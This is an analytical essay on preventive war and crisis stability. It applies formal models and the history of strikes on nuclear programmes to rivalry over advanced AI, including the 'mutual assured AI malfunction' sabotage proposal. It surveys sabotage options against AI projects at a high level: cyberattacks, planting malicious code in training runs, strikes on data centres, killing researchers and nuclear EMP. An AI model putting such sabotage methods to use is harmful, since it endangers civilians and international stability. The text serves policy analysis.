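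Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 60% to 10% in ten steps of five points, one per period, there would be no war, because the rival could make up for each step by giving it a large enough share of that period's prize, starting with 95%. A state that installs new software across its forces overnight leaves no time for such concessions, even if it would be willing to make them.

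A declining state may also attack when it will probably lose. If its chance of winning is 30% today and will fall to 5% after deployment, fighting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 resembles this case. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites it as an example of desperation driving a state into a disastrous war. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own, but an American embargo was draining their oil reserves and they expected to be weaker later.

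In the bottom row, the declining state will lose everything after the current period, but it does not attack because war would be too costly. With a shift this large, it would attack if war cost less than 5, which is half the value of everything the two states will ever divide. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is the strongest reason to expect peace. That reason is weaker if a government thinks its rival's success would destroy its own state anyway.

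### Uncertainty about what the rival is building

The example assumes that everybody can see the shift coming, but a state may not know whether its rival has decided to build a new weapon. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If outsiders could see at once that a state had begun building a decisive weapon, they would attack, so the state would not begin and there would be no war. When a state can build in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack on suspicion.

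Suppose that the two states now split a prize worth 10 in total, with 60% going to the first state and 40% to the second. The second state may be secretly building a technology that will cut the first state's chance of winning a war from 60% to 10%. War would reduce each state's payoff by 1, so attacking now is worth 5 to the first state. Waiting is worth 6 if the suspicion is false, but only 0.6 if it is true, because the first state keeps its share today and loses everything later. It therefore does better by attacking if it sees more than about a 19% chance that the suspicion is true, even though an attack at 20% would be a mistake four times out of five.

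If the suspicious state stood to lose 3 from war instead of 1, it would attack only if it thought the chance that its rival was building the technology was above 56%. An attack is therefore more likely to hit a state that is building nothing when the attacker has little to lose from war, as Debs and Monteiro also concluded. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

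The other state gets 4 if it builds nothing, 3 if its rival discovers the project and attacks, and 9.4 if it deploys unnoticed. It will therefore build in secret unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 84%, and few intelligence services could guarantee detection of a hidden programme at that rate.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), also considered how long the shift in power would last. When one side already has a new technology, they found, war is more likely if the other side is likely to get it too and the resulting shift would be large and lasting. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one is much closer to getting it, and if both fear that whoever gets it first will then attack. That fear matters a great deal when the lead is temporary, because a state might accept a few months of weakness, but not if it expects its rival to attack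 during them.

### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the best evidence of how governments act on such fears. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered it if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

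Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reproduced this figure in 2020 from the original data and code. That confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the pattern holds in other cases.

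Most attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr during the Iran–Iraq War, and the American bombing of Iraqi facilities in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks between 1941 and early 2012. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

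Governments have thought about attacking much more often than they have attacked. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but that India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, and got no encouragement. The Soviet Union had also considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, according to William Perry, then defence secretary, but the two countries reached a deal.

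The reasons these governments held back are less clear. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no statistical evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks, but Fuhrmann's account of individual cases suggests that both can matter. American officials spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India feared condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush expected that the US Air Force could easily bomb Syria's reactor, but he refused Israel's request to do it because of the likely political backlash. The statistics and the cases may differ because the data include many attacks that governments considered but never carried out, and fear of retaliation can stop a raid even if it doesn't stop a cabinet from discussing one.

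### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China

The United States had an unusually strong reason for a preventive attack in the late 1940s, because it was the only nuclear power and knew it would not remain so. Some officials continued to call for war after the Soviet test of 1949. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed in a speech that Americans become "aggressors for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter he was ready to bomb Soviet nuclear sites.

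NSC-68, a review of national security policy, rejected preventive war in April 1950. It argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant and that a surprise nuclear attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. President Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether Americans owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954, official policy again ruled out preventive war.

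In the terms of the worked example, the coming shift in power was large, but c was also large because Lieutenant General Harmon's findings implied a long war in Europe. The moral objections were probably sincere too, but principle and calculation supported the same decision, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb in the early 1960s. Fuhrmann reports that American officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners concluded the following spring that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, and that an attack would only delay China's acquiring one. In September 1964 President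 Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead, and it took place a month later.

The US government's estimate of how much a Chinese bomb would matter fell between 1963 and 1964, even though China's programme had become no less advanced. Kennedy feared a large shift in power, whereas Johnson's advisers expected a small one, and in the model a small shift doesn't justify a war.

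### Osirak and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. An Iranian raid nine months earlier had caused only minor damage. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, but Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, argued that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make several bombs.

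The raid removed the reactor, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the raid also led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with far more focus and determination, and Iraq was nearly able to make them when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work. Iraq might eventually have begun such an effort anyway, so it is uncertain how much the raid was to blame.

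Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom*. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important facilities were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. But an attack that early is also the hardest to justify under international law, and the attacker is most likely to be wrong about what the target intends.

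In Fearon's model, one war settles the dispute forever, whereas an air raid usually only delays the rival. Even a short delay can be worthwhile. The declining state has a 60% share of the prize and will lose everything in the next period unless it acts. Delaying its rival's deployment by three periods is worth about 1.46 to that state, so a raid makes sense only if the resulting losses, including those from any retaliation, are smaller than that. The state will face the same decision again when the delay ends, perhaps against a rival that has moved its work underground.

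Iran has been the main test since then. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied. They noted that Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, and that it had spread its facilities over several sites, perhaps including secret ones. The first point no longer applied by 2025, because Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and the United States then struck three nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer.

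An analysis in Lawfare credits the American strikes with setting back Iran's programme and says they appeared to help bring about a ceasefire. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That stock is harder to destroy than buildings because it fits in a few vehicles and can be moved.

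American forces attacked Iran again in 2026, which suggests that the first round had not settled the dispute over its nuclear programme, although the governments involved also had other quarrels. It is too early to say how much the 2026 attacks delayed Iran's nuclear work. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, had warned that Midnight Hammer might set a precedent for nuclear powers to justify preventive strikes. During the fighting in March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which showed that AI infrastructure can also be a target.

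### How likely an attack over AI is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They identify variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. The main variables closely resemble the conditions in the formal models. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that they think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

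| What leaders believe about AGI | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| It brings explosive growth and decisive military power | p′ is far below p |
| The change will be rapid | The whole fall comes in one period |
| The first state's advantage will last | p′ stays low |

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and they kept this conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, uses Fearon's 1995 argument to argue for a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Katzke and Futerman share this worry.

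Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments will see superintelligence as decisive, whereas Burdette and Demelash treat this as a belief that leaders may or may not hold. A government that is unsure whether AGI will arrive soon, or whether it would help an army much, has less reason to start a war over it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that any technological lead would probably be short and that nobody would be sure of its size or duration. They expect this to discourage dramatic action.

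An attack on an AI programme would also be much harder than the attack on Osirak. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work in one place. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. In the example's terms, such an attack would have a high cost and a low chance of success.

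Falling behind is also less frightening for a country that has a good chance of catching up. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. Espionage would then serve China much better than an attack, which might destroy the research it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company.

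These are good reasons to think a large war over AI is unlikely, but they apply less to small attacks. A cyberattack, an act of sabotage or the assassination of a researcher requires few resources and may be hard to trace. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, while limited attacks may look safer to the attacker and can still escalate. Some analysts propose basing deterrence on the threat of such sabotage, an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

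The United States might also be the attacker. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* calls for American agencies to study what it would take to stop China from getting AGI first, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. The paper acknowledges that such strikes could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea "the height of recklessness", since it would mean attacking a nuclear power because of what its computers might do.

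Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state has deployed first and would now win a war 90% of the time, but expects this to fall back to 40% when its rival catches up. This makes the leader the declining state, and fighting now is worth 8 to it, while waiting is worth at most 3.7. The leader also already knows that the technology works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack based on a forecast.

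If a rival expects the leader to attack to preserve its monopoly, the rival has a reason to attack before the leader deploys, as Bas and Coe's model suggests. Anything that makes the leader's attack less likely should therefore also make the rival's less tempting. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States had much the same incentive to preserve its nuclear monopoly by force in the late 1940s and didn't act on it. But it lacked the means to win quickly, which a state with a decisive AI might have.

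### Ambiguity and belief

Sarah Kreps, who studied the nuclear attacks with Fuhrmann, argues for a fast and open race because she considers the years before AGI arrives dangerous. Kreps and colleagues compare those years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Private companies add to the uncertainty because they build most AI, on timelines that governments don't control. A state that can't tell how close its rival is to AGI may decide it is safer to strike early.

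Her call for speed is hard to reconcile with Powell's result. Openness should help, since secret building causes the mistaken attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model. But a fast transition concentrates the shift in power into a short time, and in the worked example that was the difference between war and peace. A long transition, though, leaves more years in which somebody might miscalculate. If each ambiguous year carried a 2% chance of war, the total chance over twenty years would be 33%. A five-year race would be safer if its yearly risk stayed below about 8%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument for speed depends on a guess about how much a fast race would raise the yearly risk.

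Kreps may also have overestimated how long the ambiguity will last. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one hurries.

Mueller thinks stability depends less on how fast AGI progresses or what its real effects are than on what leaders believe about both. A state might attack to stop a rival from getting a weapon that could never have worked, while a government that dismissed AGI as hype would see no reason to attack even if the danger to it were real. The invasion of Iraq supports Mueller's view, as does the change in American thinking about China's bomb between 1963 and 1964.

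His view also implies limits to what the openness Kreps proposes could achieve. She would let rivals track computing power, energy use and published test results, and she hopes that AGI could help governments predict how a crisis would unfold. A rival could use such information to judge how far a programme has advanced, but not what a government would do with the technology or whether a model that scores well on tests could help defeat an army. Two governments could draw opposite conclusions about the balance of power from the same test scores.

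Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the US government has little control over such claims, because companies and individuals with more influence over public opinion have strong incentives to make large claims that attract investment. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that warning policymakers how powerful AI may become could also make them more likely to consider a preventive attack. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, since leaders who learned this late and all at once would have little time to find an alternative to attacking.

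## Deterring deployment by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to sabotage the project instead of starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no great power would dare to make a bid for AI dominance if it expected its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

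### The proposal

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state that builds superintelligence alone threatens its rivals, because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system endangers everyone if it doesn't. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds. This will be fairly easy, because training a leading AI model takes large data centres that rivals can hack or hit with missiles.

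A state could escalate its response in steps, beginning with espionage to learn how far its rival had got. It could then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Next, it would launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, then physical strikes if the cyberattacks failed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments on both sides (ASI is artificial superintelligence), also lists hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and assassinating leading researchers. The most extreme step it lists is setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

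Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers and that governments should make it more stable. The evidence for the first claim is thin. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr observes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think this way yet. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security similarly finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

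A commenter in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper presents what its writers want as inevitable in an attempt to make it happen. This worry is reasonable, because a government that believes its rivals are certain to attack its data centres has a reason to prepare its own attacks. But the claim could also come true without the paper's influence, if leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive.

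### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| The response | Devastating retaliation | Disruption of the project |
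| Its timing | After the attack | Before deployment |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |
| The result if deterrence fails | Catastrophe for both sides | A delay, unless the conflict spreads |

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish its attacker. Retaliation would not bring back a destroyed city, so strategists have long worried that an enemy might doubt the threat. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop its rival from getting what it wants, which strategists call denial. Sabotage gives the saboteur more time, so a state has a selfish reason to carry out the threat, which makes the threat more believable. Deterrence under MAIM can also fail on a small scale, since states could sabotage one another several times without a catastrophe.

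The same selfish motive makes MAIM less stable, because a state that gains by acting early will be tempted to act on suspicion. Mazarr argues that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten to strike first. He grants that the superpowers also tried to escape mutual vulnerability by building weapons suited to a first strike. But a secure ability to retaliate reduced the reward for going first, and MAIM depends on keeping that reward high.

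### How reliable the threat has to be

Suppose a state values finishing superintelligence alone at 10, holding back at 0, and having its project sabotaged at −5. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. For sabotage to succeed, the rival has to notice the project in time, decide to act and then disable it. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of success is only 51%, and the state will race. Deterrence would require each step to be about 87% likely.

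A state would be easier to deter if it valued victory less or feared sabotage more. But the people most likely to race are those who think superintelligence would be decisive, and they would value victory at well above 10.

### Seeing the project

In an early RAND critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made unreliable intelligence one of their main objections. Predicting how a system will affect the balance of power is also harder than knowing what a laboratory has built. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might watch the American project closely and still fail to recognize the danger.

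The reply is that American companies probably can't keep Chinese spies out, and that even an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years. If the change were much faster, a rival might not notice in time. If it were much slower, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage, and the rival would have no reason to attack. Delaney thinks the likely speeds lie between these extremes. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.

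Good spying can also remove the motive for sabotage because, as Mueller suggested, China may prefer to steal a trained model. The strongest answer is that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might not be able to run as many copies of a stolen model or improve it as quickly, and would still fall behind. MAIM therefore seems most likely to apply to a rival that has good spies but too few chips to keep up with a stolen model.

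### Agreeing on what crosses the line

A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, but Mazarr expects progress towards superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. The usual candidate for a red line is the point at which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, but that could also happen gradually. The leader in the race could add a little computing power at a time and never give its rival an obvious occasion to act. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that this red line would also come too late, and that states would need to set earlier ones.

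Delaney, whose review draws on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's answer to the critics, replies that an unclear line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Delaney also suggests that a state could reveal its red lines by how it responds, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

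The comparison with aircraft supports MAIM less than it seems to. NATO's response to an intruder may be uncertain, but everyone agrees where the border is, and radar can usually show who has crossed it. With AI, states dispute both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. Minor sabotage may also fail as a warning, because training runs often go wrong by accident and the victim may mistake secret sabotage for an ordinary fault. To make the warning clear, the saboteur would have to admit responsibility, which would give the victim a grievance and time to protect its other data centres.

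The RAND critics feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and might attack because of a misunderstanding. An unclear threshold for attack can make a leader more careful, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

### Disabling it

A saboteur would face hundreds of sites, and a state that expected an attack could move its work into hardened underground data centres or divide a training run among many places. Mazarr adds that a state which reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to prevent it, so the threat of sabotage could make a state hurry.

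Delaney argues that computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to attack, and that hardening it would take time and money. A saboteur might not need to destroy anything. If it could plant malicious code in a training run, or convincingly claim that it had, the victim might not trust its own model with military work. This seems a more promising threat than bombing hundreds of buildings. But a victim sure of winning by deploying quickly might risk using a corrupted model, which would endanger everyone.

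Iran's drone attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during its war with the United States, tested how easily weapons can disable a data centre. Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and putting out the fires caused water damage. Amazon warned that the physical damage would prolong recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

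The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, since drones are cheap and Amazon could not fix the damage by restarting the machines. They are weaker evidence that a state could stop a great power's AI project this way. The buildings were close to Iran and far from the American mainland, and they served ordinary customers, many of whom could move elsewhere. A large training run is harder to move than a customer's website, because it needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But a superpower would defend the site better, and might have another one ready.

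For MAIM to last, both sides must also leave their most valuable technology exposed. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should not pursue the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can watch its projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Few governments would accept this willingly. The same weakness would let in thieves and terrorists, and a state that quietly strengthened its defences would gain an advantage.

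### Stopping short of a wider war

Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and a missile strike on an American data centre would put that record at risk. The attacker might underestimate how important the data centre is to its owner. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres are becoming more valuable targets as government agencies rely on AI for daily decisions, cybersecurity and emergencies. David Deptula, a retired American general quoted by Fortune (2026), expects data infrastructure to connect long-range weapons, aircraft, space systems and missile defences. An attacker trying only to delay an AI project might therefore seem to be blinding the other side's armed forces before a larger attack.

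Delaney suggests that building data centres in remote places, away from military and civilian infrastructure, would reduce deaths from an attack and the danger of escalation. This would help with data centres used only for training, but not if the armed forces used the same computers or the attacker believed they did.

The worked example in the discussion of preventive war gives a rough idea of the risk a saboteur should accept. Delaying a rival's deployment by three periods was worth about 1.46 to the declining state. If that state would lose 10 in a wider war, equal to the value of everything the two states would ever divide, sabotage is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below about 15%. If it would lose 50, the limit is about 3%. A cyberattack might meet that standard, but a missile strike on the American mainland probably would not.

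Steps that are more likely to disable the project are generally also more likely to start a war. Hacking has become a normal part of relations between great powers, but engineers can repair most of the damage. Delaney thinks that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set American AI back by years, and that missile defences probably couldn't prevent them all. But a president who saw nuclear missiles coming could not be sure that they would explode above the atmosphere. Even if they did, the loss of electricity across a continent could kill many people.

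Delaney also gives reasons Washington might back down after an attack. American voters care little about strategic dominance but would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return, since a government frightened enough to attack should also be frightened enough to stop racing. If China attacked American projects while continuing its own, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate. Washington might also misjudge the threat, because many of Beijing's past "final warnings" led to nothing. Or hawks might win the argument by calling restraint weakness.

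### Delaney's estimate, and whether MAIM is desirable

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, about a 60% chance that it would act if it expected this, and about a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. This is consistent with his earlier view, since he and Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. These figures are not based on a statistical record, because nobody has yet tried to deter a superintelligence project.

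The 25% is also not the chance that MAIM would keep the peace. Delaney counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, whereas perfect deterrence would involve no attacks. He recognises that Washington might not race, or not race visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to back down. Such peaceful success would add to his 25%, and a war that began with sabotage would not count towards it.

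To assess whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares three futures. In one, sabotage leads to nuclear war; in another, it leads to a long joint slowdown; and in the third, China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks the safety problems are manageable, or that sharing the future with China's government would be very bad, may prefer the United States to race ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the dangers of racing, but still allows that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. Mazarr would rather make society and its AI systems resilient enough that an attack would gain little.

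These preferences lead to opposite policies. A government that wanted MAIM to work would leave its own data centres easy to attack and plan how to attack its rival's. One that wanted to race would harden its data centres, threaten severe retaliation and try to convince China that it had nothing to fear. Research on verification is useful in either case, because it would help leaders check what a rival is doing rather than guess.

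### The dispute over intervening in China

Most discussions of MAIM imagine an American lead and a Chinese saboteur. Jacob Stokes considered the reverse in August 2026. One of the nine recommendations in the CNAS summary is that Washington hold an exercise to explore "when and how" it might act to keep China from building AGI. Another is to set up diplomatic channels with allies and with China to discuss AGI. The summary does not mention military strikes.

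*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's report as saying that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It also quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

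Headlines presented this as a call to attack. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes the idea of bombing directly to a former Obama official. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting strikes. Stokes wanted the government to study strikes, including preventive ones, which is different from recommending them. Such studies are fairly ordinary. RAND already runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis.

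However, the distinction between studying an attack and planning one may not reassure the target country. Chinese commentators reacted angrily. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from a news site in Shanghai, accused the report of using a technology that does not exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on a Chinese-language site in Canada, made the same charge. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but complained that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile.

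Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, rejects Stokes's comparison with nuclear weapons. In 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese news report, he says that AGI will be the foundation of nearly all future technology, much like the internet, and that nobody would call the internet a weapon. He thinks the proposal reflects American impatience in the AI race.

Peng leaves out the military uses of the internet and of AGI, but still identifies a serious difficulty for MAIM, which depends on both sides accepting that some AI projects are threatening enough to provoke sabotage. If Chinese leaders agree with Peng, they will see an American threat against their data centres as an attempt to hold back their whole economy, and will probably protect the data centres instead of slowing down. They might still be willing to sabotage an American project that frightened them,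 since a government can see a rival's AI as a weapon while considering its own peaceful.

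## Crises after deployment: surprise attack and machine speed

Once a new technology is in service, it is present in every later crisis between its owner and its rivals. A crisis can turn into a war that neither side wants if each fears that the other is about to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) compared this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may want to let him. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it.

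### When striking first looks safer

Suppose a government believes there is a probability q that its rival is about to strike. If it strikes first, it is sure to suffer a loss a when the rival's surviving forces retaliate. If it waits, it loses b if the rival strikes and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is qb. Striking first therefore looks better once q exceeds a/b.

Let b be 100. If a is 40, the government will strike only if it sees more than a 40% chance of attack. A technology that destroys more of the rival's weapons on the ground might cut a to 10, and then any chance above 10% is enough. If the rival has a secure second strike, a is close to 100, and the government would have to be almost certain of an attack to strike first.

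The rival can do this calculation too. Its own threshold may still be 40%, but it now faces a government that would attack with much less provocation, so it has more reason to expect an attack. The deployer knows its rival is more afraid, so it has more to fear as well.

Suppose, for example, that before deployment each state knows only that the other's value of a is between 20 and 60, with every value equally likely. Each also thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will strike regardless of its a, through accident or recklessness. The expected loss from waiting is then 5, which is less than any possible a, so neither state strikes out of fear and the chance of attack stays at 5%. Now one state deploys, and its a falls to between 0 and 20.

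| Who is deciding | Chance of attack it sees | It strikes if its a is below | Resulting chance that it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 5% | 5 | 29% |
| Rival | 29% | 29 | 26% |
| Deployer | 26% | 26 | 100% |
| Rival | 100% | 100 | 100% |

In the top row, a quarter of the deployer's possible values of a are below 5. Together with the 5% chance that it strikes regardless, this makes the chance of a strike 29%. That risk is high enough to frighten some possible rivals into striking, and the danger from those rivals then frightens every possible deployer into striking. War becomes certain, although both states would have preferred peace and only one of them deployed anything. The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the deployer's a could not fall below 5, this chain of fear would never start.

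The calculation leaves out the options between attacking and doing nothing. A frightened government can send submarines to sea, disperse its bombers, or telephone the other side. Waiting an hour also brings new information, whereas a strike is irreversible. The formula equates a catastrophe that a leader causes with a gamble that has the same average loss, which few leaders would do. No government has ever launched a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed rival, even during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. This may mean that leaders thought retaliation was nearly certain, never believed an attack was likely, or do not reason this way at all.

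The remedy would be much the same in each case. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" on warning of one. A new deployment is most dangerous in a crisis if it makes such forces vulnerable.

### Finding and intercepting the weapons

A state that could track its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers would have a lower a. The rival would have a higher b, because it would lose more by waiting. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI can now track such targets by combining satellite sensors, drones, hacked phones and computer vision. He compares this to the apps American insurers use to monitor drivers, which can tell from a phone's position and movements when a customer drives, how they brake, and whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

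The comparison works better for missile launchers than for submarines. A launcher travels by road with an escort, and its crew may well carry phones and follow routines. A submerged submarine gives off very little that a satellite can detect, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. Spying on the crew's phones might reveal when it leaves port, but not where it is three weeks later. Bracken also writes that no technical advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. Fearon thinks those counters would preserve the ability to retaliate even against AGI. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable an arsenal before its owner noticed and intervened.

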